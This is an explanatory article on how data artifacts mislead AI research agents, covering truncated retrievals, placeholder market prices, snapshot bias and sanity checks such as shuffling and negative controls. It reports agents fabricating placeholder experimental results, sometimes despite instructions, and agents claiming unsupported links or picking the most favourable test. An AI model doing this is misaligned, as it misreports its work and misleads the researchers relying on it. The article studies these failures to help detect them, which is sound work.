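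Agents rarely questioned damaged data. In 91% of the runs where truncated or corrupted data could reach the agent, it repeated the request at most once. Repeating the request would not have helped in this experiment, because the fault returned the same damaged data each time. Real row limits behave the same way, so an agent has to change the request to find out whether rows are missing.

*AgentCheck* (2026), which describes a tool for altering the responses that agents receive, reports a similar pattern in five agent set-ups. Out of ten tests for each type of fault, the set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. The pattern is better established than the exact rates, because the samples are small and most of the models in both studies are well behind the strongest now available.

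Kaynar and colleagues tried several remedies. The most elaborate was a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with code that checked the agent's answer against the outputs of its tools. It raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. It also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's own 11 steps. The monitor sometimes rejected correct answers, and for one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

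The monitor helped much less with truncated data, where wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It began to supervise the agent's steps only after an error appeared, and a truncated response contains no error, so it did not act in 224 of the 324 runs. The code checks did not help either, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

Instructing the agent to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but the rate under truncated data stayed about the same, at 40%. An honest agent can still report a wrong total if it does not know that rows are missing. Letting the agent reason before each action did help, as wrong answers under truncated data rose from 38% to 52% when the researchers removed that step.

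### A retrieval log

A monitor that sees only the agent's files also needs the number of rows the source should have returned, so the agent should log every request with its expected row count. The entries below are for the 12-month example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Full request | All records from 1 January to 31 December, with the exact address and parameters |
| Parameters left at default | Limit (250 rows), order (newest first) |
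| Rows expected | 1,200, from a separate count request for the same dates |
| Rows received | 250 in one page, all distinct, the oldest from mid-October |
| Time | Start and end of the retrieval, with the time zone |

An agent is most likely to omit the list of defaults, because its code does not contain them. It has to look them up in the current documentation and write down their values. A reader who sees "limit (250 rows)" beside a table of 250 rows can then tell that the limit explains the surge.

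The expected number of records must come from the data source. If an agent derives it from its own list of downloaded pages, the check can pass with most of the data missing, as happened when Claude Fable 5 checked its runs against its own incomplete list. Software should record the number of rows received before the agent cleans or filters them, and count distinct identifiers so that duplicates don't hide missing records.

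Existing tools produce much of this. According to its manual, scverse's *gget virus* writes a summary file after every query, with the exact command, the date, the software versions, the number of records received and the number left after filtering. One sample in the manual describes a failed search for complete HIV-1 genomes from human hosts. The program had received 8,500 records when two batches of 1,000 failed and a page timed out, and the final number of sequences was zero. Someone who saw only that zero might conclude that no such genomes exist, so a log should also record errors. The samples do not include an expected number of records, so an agent would have to add one.

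The log should record the time of each request because sources change. If the agent retrieved 1,200 records and a later count gives 1,215, the time helps a reader check whether the other 15 were added after the retrieval or the agent missed them. The log should also list the count for each request separately, since extra records in one month can hide missing records in another when only the total is checked.

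Software can stop the analysis when the number of rows received differs from the number expected, and resume it only once the agent fetches the missing rows or explains the gap. If the agent kept no log, a reader can often still query the data source for the expected number, provided the paper states the dates and filters.

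## Checking what the recorded values mean

Once the rows are complete, someone has to find out what the values behind the result record. Some may not be observations, and others may describe a different time from the one the agent's conclusion is about.

### Zeros, 999s and default categories

Some datasets mark a missing number with an impossible one, such as 999. If 99 people in a survey are 40 years old and the file has 999 for one person who gave no age, the average age is 49.6. That figure looks ordinary, although nobody is known to be over 40. Zeros that stand for missing data are harder to spot because a zero can also be a real value. A rain gauge, for example, may report 0 both on a dry day and when it is broken. The same problem arises in AI safety tests if the software records "safe" when scoring fails.

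Categories can be placeholders too. Raydata's *PM1c + PM1d — Category slicing and stability check*, a research note apparently written by an AI agent, looked for the kinds of question on which prices were least accurate at Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. Polymarket's category field was empty for 490 of the 491 markets in the sample, so the analysis guessed categories from the markets' names. About 35% of the markets fitted none of its rules and were labelled "other".

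The Brier score for prices in the "other" category rose from 0.080 in the first half of 2025 to 0.156 in early 2026. The score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The category contains every market the rules missed, so a new type of market could raise the score even if prices for every existing type stayed equally accurate. According to the note, the analysis cannot separate a change in the mix of markets from a real decline in accuracy, and spending on the next experiment is postponed.

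### Prices in markets without real orders

A contract on Polymarket, or on its US competitor Kalshi, pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of $0.30 as a 30% probability. The bid is the highest price anyone currently offers to pay, and the ask is the lowest price anyone offers to accept. The spread is the ask minus the bid, and the midpoint is the average of the two. With a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40, the spread is $0.06 and the midpoint is $0.37.

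The midpoint between the bid and the ask is a reasonable estimate of an event's probability when buyers and sellers compete. A bid of $0.01 and an ask of $0.99 contain hardly any information about the event, because a trader can place both orders on almost any event at little risk. Their midpoint is still $0.50, which looks like an even chance.

An agent may see a midpoint of $0.50 where a person using the website would not. Polymarket's site displays the midpoint only if the spread is at most $0.10, and otherwise shows the last traded price. The API request described in Polymarket's *Get midpoint price* returns the plain average of bid and ask. Kalshi returns only bids, so the agent has to calculate the ask. The ask for "yes" is $1 minus the highest bid for "no", so if the highest bids for "yes" and "no" are both 1 cent, the midpoint is also $0.50.

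In a constructed example, an agent downloads 1,000 markets that have since resolved, with the bid and ask as they stood a week earlier.

| Markets | Number | Bid and ask | Midpoint | Resolved yes |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| No real orders | 400 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Truly priced near 0.50 | 60 | Close together | About 0.50 | 30 |
| Priced elsewhere | 540 | Various | Not near 0.50 | Not used |

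The agent selects every market with a midpoint near 0.50. It finds 460, of which 50 resolved yes, and reports that events priced at 50% happen only 11% of the time. It may add that traders overestimate dramatic events. If the agent drops the markets with wide spreads, 60 remain, of which 30 (50%) resolved yes.

A significance test would not have prevented the mistake. The 95% confidence interval for 50 out of 460 runs from about 8% to 14%, well below 50%, and adding more markets of the same kind would only narrow it. The interval for the correct result is much wider, from about 38% to 62%.

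Few of the untraded markets resolve yes, which is expected because many events have a separate market for each possible outcome and only one outcome can win. The agent can therefore also find placeholder prices by comparing the summed prices of mutually exclusive outcomes with 1, as Dalen (2026) proposes in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*. If five candidates for one office all have a price of 0.50, the total is 2.50, so the prices cannot all be probabilities.

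Any spread limit below 0.98 would fix the constructed example, but choosing a limit for real markets takes more judgment. Dubach, in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, reports a median spread of about 4 cents for Polymarket markets priced between 0.40 and 0.60, and 13 to 18 cents for those priced below 0.10. A 10-cent limit would therefore remove at least half of the markets priced below 0.10, many of which may have real orders. The agent should report how the result changes with the limit.

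Weighting by trading volume avoids a sharp cutoff. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) weights each market by the square root of its volume, with a minimum weight of 1. If each of the 60 real markets had a volume of 10,000 and the other 400 had none, the weighted share of yes outcomes would be 47%. That is close to the correct answer, though the placeholder prices still pull it down slightly. The paper also warns that midpoints may be out of date in thinly traded markets that resolve far in the future.

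A spread limit also misses placeholder prices at the bottom of the scale. *Phantom Liquidity*, by the weather-trading project DiveEdge, describes Kalshi contracts with an ask of 1 cent that the project's model gave a 25–40% chance of winning. These looked like its best opportunities, but they lost. When the project checked the order books, it found no bids for the contracts. A bid of 0 and an ask of 1 cent are only 1 cent apart, so the contracts would pass any spread limit. DiveEdge now also requires a bid of at least 2 cents, some trading in the past day and at least 12 hours until settlement.

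DiveEdge concluded that the prices were not real and its model had not yet been tested. This is probably too generous to the model. The prices may have been real, since an ask of 1 cent for "yes" can correspond to a 99-cent bid for "no" from someone who is nearly certain. More importantly, the contracts lost whether or not anyone could have bought them. If 15 independent contracts each had a 25% chance of winning, all 15 would lose only about 1% of the time. The evidence here is weaker, because contracts on the same day's weather are not independent and DiveEdge's own win counts are inconsistent. Untradeable prices are a reason to discard a claim about profit, but the losses are still evidence that the forecasts were wrong. DiveEdge also says the model was overconfident about unlikely temperatures.

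### Placeholder data that an agent creates

The term "placeholder" describes a different fault in an early result about research agents. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the coding agent Claude Code, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments for 10 machine-learning research tasks. In 8 of them, the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data instead of a completed experiment.

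The agent's logs showed that such problems often began when an experiment crashed or a required software package was missing. The agent then made up plausible results to fill the gap, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. This is fabrication rather than misreading a source, whereas every number in the example of the 1,000 markets came from the source.

Human reviewers mostly read the papers and noticed implausible values, such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should have given about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs found more cases. Both could still miss a placeholder value from a real source, because the number can look plausible and the code can be correct.

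The 8 out of 10 figure is now mainly of historical interest. The model dates from early 2025, and with only 10 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely fabricated results in later tests by Fei and colleagues, although their tasks and definitions were different.

### Snapshots read as history

Snapshots often misrepresent the past because a field's content has changed. Polymarket describes its "outcomePrices" field as implied probabilities, for example 0.20 for yes and 0.80 for no. After a market resolves, the field contains the result instead, as 1 and 0, according to Raydata's *PM1 — Polymarket Baseline Calibration* (2026). An agent that compared this field with the outcomes of resolved markets would wrongly conclude that Polymarket had predicted every outcome correctly.

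The agent needs the price from before the outcome was known, which may be stored elsewhere. The data company Dune has a table that gives only the latest price of each Polymarket contract and the time it was last updated. Kalshi keeps the price history of older settled markets at a separate address, so an agent that looks only in the usual place may find nothing and use the current price instead. To avoid such mix-ups, *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) stores order books, trades and outcomes as separate timestamped records and replays them in order when testing trading agents on past markets.

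Revised figures cause a similar error. If a statistics office announces economic growth of 1% and later revises it to 2%, a table downloaded today may contain only the 2%. An agent using that table to study how share prices reacted to the announcement would match that day's prices with a figure the office had not yet published.

Deleted items can create a false trend. Suppose people write 1,000 posts on a site every month, and each month 2% of the surviving posts disappear. After a year, about 785 remain from the oldest month, so activity seems to have grown by 27%. A completeness check against the site's current total would pass, because the site no longer has the deleted posts either. To detect the deletions, the agent would need an older copy of the data or a record of what was deleted.

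Items that have not finished can distort a result even more. Suppose there are 100 prediction markets, each on whether a different event will happen before 31 December. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 10 markets will have resolved yes, but none can resolve no until the deadline. An agent that keeps only resolved markets in June will find that 100% of them resolved yes, while the share at the end of the year will be about 20%. The agent should select markets by their scheduled end date and wait until they have all ended.

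Some items stay unfinished because of a software fault. The Margin's *2026-W20 · agent findings* (2026), the log of an AI agent that looks for betting opportunities, lists 295 college baseball predictions with no recorded results. The agent noticed that the program that records outcomes was not processing them. A success rate based only on finished predictions would have left them out without warning.

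### Why long-lived items are overrepresented

A snapshot of current items overrepresents long-lived ones, because an item that lasts longer is more likely to be there when the agent looks. A short calculation gives the size of the error.

Let T be the duration of an item in days, and p(t) the share of all items that last t days. Suppose n items start each day and this rate stays constant. Items with duration t are still present at a random moment if they started within the previous t days, so there are on average n × p(t) × t of them. Adding these up over all durations gives n × E[T] items, where E[T] is the true mean duration. The share of current items that last t days is therefore

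t × p(t) / E[T].

To get the mean duration of the current items, multiply each duration t by this share and add up the results:

Σ t × [t × p(t) / E[T]] = Σ t² × p(t) / E[T] = E[T²] / E[T].

If half of all items last 1 day and half last 9 days, E[T] is 5 and E[T²] is (1 + 81) / 2 = 41, so the snapshot gives a mean of 41 / 5 = 8.2 days. Counting gives the same result. If five items of each kind start every day, a snapshot at a random moment will contain, on average, 5 short ones and 45 long ones, and their mean duration is also 8.2 days.

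The excess equals the variance of the durations divided by their mean, here 16 / 5 = 3.2 days. It disappears only if all items last equally long. An agent can also underestimate the mean duration. It usually cannot see how long current items will last, so it may use their age so far. Items in a snapshot are, on average, halfway through their lives, so their mean age is (5 + 3.2) / 2 = 4.1 days, below the true mean duration of 5.

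The bias affects any characteristic linked to duration. If the 9-day items are difficult bug reports and the 1-day items are easy ones, difficult bugs will make up 90% of a list of open reports, although they are only half of all bugs. An agent can avoid this by taking every item that started in a past period and following each one to its end. If it has only the snapshot but later learns the final durations, it can weight each item by 1 divided by its duration, which brings the mean duration back to 5 days.

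### Documented cases

There seems to be no well-documented case of a research agent publishing a finding that someone later traced to placeholder quotes or a snapshot, so the worked examples above are constructed. Several published accounts come close, but most are by small trading projects reporting on themselves, and it is not always clear whether an AI agent wrote them.

The clearest correction of a published claim involves missing rows. Raydata's baseline note concluded that Polymarket's prices were too accurate for a forecasting strategy to beat. The company's founder then asked for a check of smaller markets, and *PM1b — Polymarket Long-Tail Correction* found that the data service returned errors beyond roughly the first 950 records, so the sample had included only markets with over $7 million in trades. With a filter for market size, three of five size bands had a Brier score above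 0.12, the limit Raydata had set for accurate prices.

The correction may have repeated the mistake within each volume band. It took at most 200 markets per band, and the median volume was $99,793 in the $10,000–$100,000 band and $495,907 in the $100,000–$500,000 band. Medians so close to the upper limits suggest that the sample again consisted of the largest markets.

The correction also dealt with markets that had never traded. These made up most of the group below $10,000, and Raydata set the group aside even though its Brier score was nominally above the limit. A placeholder price of 0.50 could produce such a score, because it scores 0.25 whether the outcome is yes or no. If Raydata had not noticed the missing trades, the smallest markets might have looked like an opportunity.

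The Margin's agent caught a false finding by checking it against results. Its model gave Kalshi temperature contracts an average chance of 31.9%, while the market priced them at 23.9%, which suggested that they were underpriced by 8 points. But only 23.8% of 475 settled predictions came true. The gap came from the model's overconfidence, not a data artifact. The comparison was valid only because the agent had excluded 289 earlier predictions, which its software had scored incorrectly by confusing daily low and high temperatures.

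The same log includes an earlier return of 815% on cheap contracts, dismissed as an artifact of the model's overconfidence. Unrealistic prices could also produce such a return. If an agent in a test is allowed to buy 100 contracts at 1 cent each, 9 winners produce a return of 800%, even if nobody was selling at that price.

Another error came from confusing dates. *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, from Free Systems, describes a trading agent that a political scientist built for Kalshi. The agent gave Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both houses of Congress in 2026, against a market price of 20%, and ranked this as its best bet. He read its reasoning and found that it treated the elections as already over. Adding the current date to the agent's instructions, with a reminder to use current information, fixed most such errors.

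*Day 15* (2026), a post on the blog Money With AI, which also appears to be written by an AI agent, reports that a request for open Polymarket markets returned 1,000 closed ones from 2023 and 2024. The author noticed the old dates and found the current markets on the website. The post also says that golfer Rory McIlroy's chance of winning the Masters fell from 64.5% to 35% in about a day, and suggests causes such as his fitness. The first figure came from an earlier post that relied on the API and the second came from the website. A difference between the sources might explain some of the fall, though the tournament was under way and a round of golf can easily move a price that far. The author could have settled the question by looking up both prices in one source's price history.

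### Checking the values

The quickest check is to list the most frequent values in each column, along with the smallest and largest. In the constructed example, 0.50 would appear at least 400 times, and 0.01 and 0.99 would appear just as often in the bid and ask columns. The list would also reveal ages of 999 and dates of 1 January 1970, the date from which many programs count time.

A frequent value is only a reason to investigate, because real values repeat too. Weather-Alpha, an autonomous trading program, listed contracts on temperatures in New York, Chicago and Austin that all had a market price of 1% and a model probability of 60%. The 60% could be a default, correct output for three similar forecasts, or the result of forecasts made before the day's temperatures were known. The listed values alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

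The next step is to read the documentation for every field the result uses. For example, Polymarket allows an outcome's price to be "null", or missing. Code that converts null to 0 would treat an unknown probability as certainty that the outcome will not happen. Some problems appear only when a field is used. Raydata found that sorting Polymarket's markets by the "volume" field compares the volumes as text, which would rank $9,000 above $10 million, and that a separate field sorts them correctly.

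Documentation may not explain what a source returns when it has no data. The sample response in Kalshi's *Get Market* gives 0.5600 for every bid, ask and last price, so it shows the format but not what an empty market looks like. An agent can find out by requesting a market that it knows has no orders. The record also includes the number of contracts available at the bid and ask, which shows more directly than the price whether there are real orders.

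A correctly labelled value may not come from the source used to determine an outcome. DiveEdge's *We Built a Weather Trading Bot. Here's What Day 1 Taught Us* describes a contract on whether Denver's high would exceed 58°F. A weather station showed 59°F, but the contract settled as no because Kalshi used an official daily report instead of the station's feed. DiveEdge attributes the difference to rounding, which is possible, although its sample calculation contains an arithmetic error. A high of 58.2°F is about 14.6°C. A feed that rounds to whole degrees Celsius would give 15°C, which converts back to 59°F, while a report that rounds the original reading would give 58°F.

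Someone should also read 20 raw rows, before any cleaning or averaging. The rows should be chosen at random from those behind the main result, because the first 20 in a file may all be recent or popular items. In the constructed example, 400 of the 460 relevant markets have placeholder prices, so 20 random rows would contain about 17 of them. A reader would see bids of 0.01 beside asks of 0.99 and notice the problem without any statistics. A sample this small can miss rarer faults. If 5% of rows are wrong, 20 random rows will include none of them about 36% of the time, and if 1% are wrong, about 82% of the time.

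Most snapshot errors leave no strange values, so the agent also has to compare the date of each record with the date of the event it describes. Kalshi gives separate times for when a market was created, last updated, opened, closed and settled, and for when the event occurred. A price used as a forecast must date from before the outcome was known, which rules out any price last updated after settlement. Many records with the same creation time are also suspicious, because a site that moves its data to a new system may give every older record the date of the move. An agent could mistake those records for a burst of activity.

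The paper should state how many rows these checks removed. Tsybko's *Does Polymarket Know Which Way BTC Will Move?* started with 23,909 bitcoin price markets and excluded those with empty price histories, quotes more than 60 seconds old, or prices for the two outcomes that disagreed by more than a cent. These exclusions removed about 0.9% of the sample, too little to change most averages much. In the constructed example, the spread limit removes 87% of the markets behind the result, so the paper should report the figures both with and without those markets.

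## Testing whether the result survives sanity checks

A complete table with correctly understood values can still lead to a false result, because the code may contain an error or the source data may have a fault that nobody thought to look for. Sanity checks can expose these problems, but each check catches only some errors, so a paper's statement that the result "passed all robustness checks" means little unless the paper names the checks.

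### What shuffling catches

Shuffling tests whether an analysis finds patterns in noise. The analyst randomly shuffles one column, which breaks any link between it and the other columns, then reruns the whole analysis. This is repeated with a new shuffle each time, perhaps 1,000 times. A real link should be stronger in the original data than in nearly all the shuffled copies. If many copies give a similar result, the original could be due to chance.

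When the analysis is repeated on shuffled data, it has to include every choice the agent made. An agent that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Shuffling reveals this problem only if the agent searches all 20 outcomes again in each shuffled copy, instead of retesting the one it picked. Ding and colleagues list disclosing all the tests tried among the steps that current systems most often omit, so a reader may have to count the tests in the run records.

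Shuffling does not expose a systematic artifact, because it breaks a false link in the data just as it breaks a real one. In the earlier 12-month example, a limit of 250 rows turned a steady 100 records a month into 50, 100 and 100 in the last three months and none before. Suppose the records are posts on a discussion site, and the agent reports that a newsletter caused a surge in posts by linking to the site in October. To test this, the agent assigns the 12 monthly counts to months at random. All three non-zero counts land in the last three months in only 1 of 220 arrangements, so p is about 0.005. The agent can correctly say that the pattern is not due to chance, but the row limit produced it and there was no surge in posts.

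A restricted version of shuffling can catch an artifact if the analyst already suspects its cause. Suppose an app diagnoses a disease from voice recordings, and 80 of the 100 patients but only 20 of the 100 healthy people are men. If the app only detects whether a voice is male, it will be right 80% of the time. Ordinary shuffling of the diagnoses lowers its accuracy to about 50%, so the original 80% looks like evidence that the app can detect the disease. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) describes shuffling the diagnoses among the men and among the women separately. Four in five men are still patients after this shuffle, so the app still scores 80%, evidently without having learned anything about the disease.

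For a data artifact, the groups could be markets with and without real orders, or records from two versions of a database. Grouping would not help with the newsletter, because the missing posts are not in the table.

### Checks for systematic artifacts

Four other checks can separate a real effect from a systematic artifact. The first three in the table apply to the newsletter, and the last applies to the earlier example of 460 prediction markets priced near 0.50. Only 11% of those markets resolved yes, because 400 of them had no real orders.

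| Check | Procedure | If the finding is real | If it is an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | Repeat the retrieval and analysis for a similar site that the newsletter never mentioned | No surge | The same surge |
| Second measure | Count new accounts per month, using a source without the row limit | A rise in October | Probably no change |
| Planted effect | Add 50 posts to May in a test copy of the source, then run everything from the request onwards | May rises by 50 | May still shows no posts |
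| Removing suspect rows | Drop the 400 markets without real orders | About 11% still resolve yes | The share rises to 50% |

A negative control has to meet two conditions, which *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out for medical research. The supposed cause must have no effect on the control, and the control must be open to the same bias as the main result. The second condition is easy to miss. If the other site gets only 10 posts a month, the limit of 250 will not cut off any of that year's 120 posts. The control will show no surge, and the agent will wrongly conclude that its retrieval works.

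Researchers seldom explain why a negative control should share the bias of the main result. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave this explanation. A control can also show no effect because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that a control may instead pick up a bias that does not affect the main result. The agent should therefore write down beforehand which bias the control is meant to detect and what would count as no effect. Economists and political scientists use a similar check called a "placebo test".

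The main danger with a second measure is that it was collected in the same faulty way as the first. If the agent fetches new accounts from the same service with the same limit, they too may seem to surge in the autumn. Disagreement between two sound measures is a reason to check the underlying records, but it doesn't refute the finding, because the newsletter might have prompted existing members to post more without attracting new ones.

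A planted effect can test a suspect step only if it is added before that step. If a service cuts off some posts before they reach the agent's table, adding 50 posts to that table won't reveal the loss, because the agent's code will find all 50. The same applies to software defaults. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, uses a program that finds regions of the genome carrying a chemical mark. The program's default setting suits narrow regions. When the mark covers broad regions, the program runs normally and returns a result that looks complete, but it breaks the regions into fragments and underestimates their total size. Planting a broad region of known width in the raw data would reveal the problem.

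Planted effects also show how small an effect an analysis can detect, which matters when an agent reports finding nothing. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) planted the effect of a defence in results from security tests of AI agents. With four runs of one model on each side of the comparison, a statistical test detected a 1-point effect in 10% of trials, a 3-point effect in 65% and a 5-point effect in all of them. A negative result from that test would be good evidence against a 5-point effect but almost no evidence against a 1-point effect.

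Reversing an effect can show whether an agent's answer depends on the data at all. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) used this test on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Claude agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without any. The study then removed the evidence from some copies of the data and reversed it in others, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell. An agent met all three conditions only 41% of the time: answering the original question correctly, reacting when the evidence was gone, and following it when it was reversed.

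In one run, an agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still gave it as the answer. On ten of the tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, so prior knowledge was probably overriding the data in some runs. An agent that confirms a well-known result may therefore be recalling it rather than deriving it from the data.

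Removing suspect rows also makes the sample smaller, and an effect can fade for that reason alone. To check for this, the agent can remove the same number of rows at random. If it drops 400 of the 460 markets at random, about 11% of the remaining 60 should still resolve yes, not 50%.

These checks are most convincing when the agent runs them before it knows the main result. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), AI agents wrote the analysis scripts, and every script had to pass positive and negative controls before it processed the real results. Running the controls first leaves less room to adjust them until they agree with the finding.

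### Two checks on the stability of an agent's answer

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, turned shuffling into a test of the agent itself. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft Research, built on the Predictability-Computability-Stability framework, which holds that a trustworthy conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data and the analysis. Their method applies to yes-or-no questions. An agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and does so many times under five small changes:

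- extra columns that have nothing to do with the question
- column names replaced with "feature1", "feature2" and so on
- column names swapped at random
- a statement before the question that the answer is probably yes
- a statement that the answer is probably no

The agent answers 100 times on the real data, 20 for each change. It then answers another 100 times on data in which the researchers have also shuffled every column separately, so that no links remain. The "Yes check" passes if the mean answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the spread of answers on real and shuffled data. If f and g are the two distributions, the overlap is

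∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx,

which is 0 when the distributions are completely separate and 1 when they are identical. The check passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

To test the checks, the team created artificial outcomes in which the other columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. At 0%, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally became more positive and the overlap shrank. In two cases the agent's answers became more negative, which was correct because both questions asked about an effect in a particular direction and the signal pointed the other way.

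The researchers then applied the checks to 11 published datasets, using OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Question | Mean answer, real data | Mean answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
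| Do age, sex and help affect how chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
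| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary by culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues find that in 6 of the 11 datasets an affirmative conclusion "is not well-supported", although a single run may support one. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was already no, so the checks did not overturn a finding and only guard against the occasional run that answers yes. All 11 datasets had at least one run with an affirmative answer.

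The question about schools was the only one where the average answer was yes but the result failed the checks, and it was a borderline case. The agent's mean answer was 55.8 on real data and 17.3 on shuffled data, so it clearly responded to something in the real data. The overlap is high because its answers on the real data varied so much, and the result would have passed with a cutoff of 0.3 instead of 0.2. It is better described as "unstable" than as "indistinguishable from noise".

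The comparison with shuffled data also exposed obvious mistakes. In one run on the shuffled data about affairs, the agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a link. The agent still wrote that the data supported a link and answered 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

Asking an agent for its confidence can't replace repeating the analysis. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the results of the other runs (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data). For 8 of the 11 datasets, 5 to 10 runs gave the same verdict as the full set at least 95% of the time, but the mortgage question needed about 100 runs.

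A data-artifact finding can easily pass both checks. Suppose an agent had received the marriage survey from the retracted divorce study, with couples who left the survey already marked as divorced. If illness made couples more likely to drop out, the agent would find a link between illness and "divorce" in the real table nearly every time, but not in the shuffled one. The finding would pass both checks even though the column does not record divorce.

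### Asking agents to refute their own claims

Someone still has to choose a check that could expose the error. Fa and Culjak propose making such a check part of every paper that relies on agents and observational data. They argue that when an agent writes a program, each failed test rules out a faulty version, whereas each further analysis of a fixed dataset can add another plausible account without ruling any out. In their view, only new experiments, controls and replications rule accounts out, so they would treat an agent's results as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

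Fa and Culjak ask authors to report a serious attempt to refute any claim not supported by an experiment. Authors would propose alternative explanations and run checks that the conclusion should fail if it results from confounding, selection, measurement error or an arbitrary analysis choice. Publishers would require data, and code that reviewers can run, and would encourage reviewers to have an agent attack the main claim. Fa and Culjak argue that lack of time no longer excuses skipping refutation, because agents make it as easy as analysis.

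Their vitamin D demonstration supports the proposal less than it seems to, because the two agents reached opposite conclusions by following different instructions. The first was told to weight the survey properly and adjust for income, education, body mass index and other factors, and the second to leave out the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Giving agents different personas was enough to produce divergent and often opposite conclusions from the same data in four fields. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between researchers of different ideologies.

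The proposal sets no standard for a serious attempt. The agent with the newsletter theory could shuffle the monthly counts, leave out December and switch to another statistical model, and the surge would survive all three. It would be better to require authors to state, before running a test, which result would make them withdraw the claim.

Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that produced the analysis should also act as its critic. They cite POPPER, a system in which agents design tests to falsify a hypothesis, as evidence that this is feasible. But *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), which introduced POPPER, measured its false positives on data with shuffled columns. This gives the system's error rate on noise but not on systematic artifacts. Fa and Culjak note that POPPER only reanalyses existing databases.

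Other studies suggest that agents seldom look for refutations on their own. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs. Of the runs that were classified, agents left claims untested in 53%, revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. The three models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the agents' reasoning, including its own.

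*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment. A model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to find the hidden rule behind them by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits. If it guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, the answer will be yes even if the rule is "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is too narrow. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess. Among models that reasoned before answering, prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the success rate from 42% to 56%. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%, so the prompts may help today's models less.

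The newsletter theory has the same structure. Looking for November posts that mention the newsletter can only support the theory, while requesting posts from May can refute it, because the theory predicts none for that month.

Newer models are better at this work but still unreliable. Huang and colleagues tested agents using models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The agents earned a perfect score in 60.8% of evaluations of data quality and 34.2% of evaluations of an analysis. They lost points for rejecting sound data as well as for missing faults, so an agent told to challenge a claim may reject it even if it is true.

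A separate critic helps only if it analyzes the problem independently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves in 95–100% of reviews. When critics wrongly endorsed an answer, they had accepted the first model's framing and checked the answer against it in 85–100% of reviews. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, recommend that the checking agent not see the first agent's reasoning and preferably run on a different model. A person or another agent who knows the question and the data source, but has not read the first agent's explanation, should therefore choose the decisive test, though the first agent can run it.

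### A laboratory that withheld its own result

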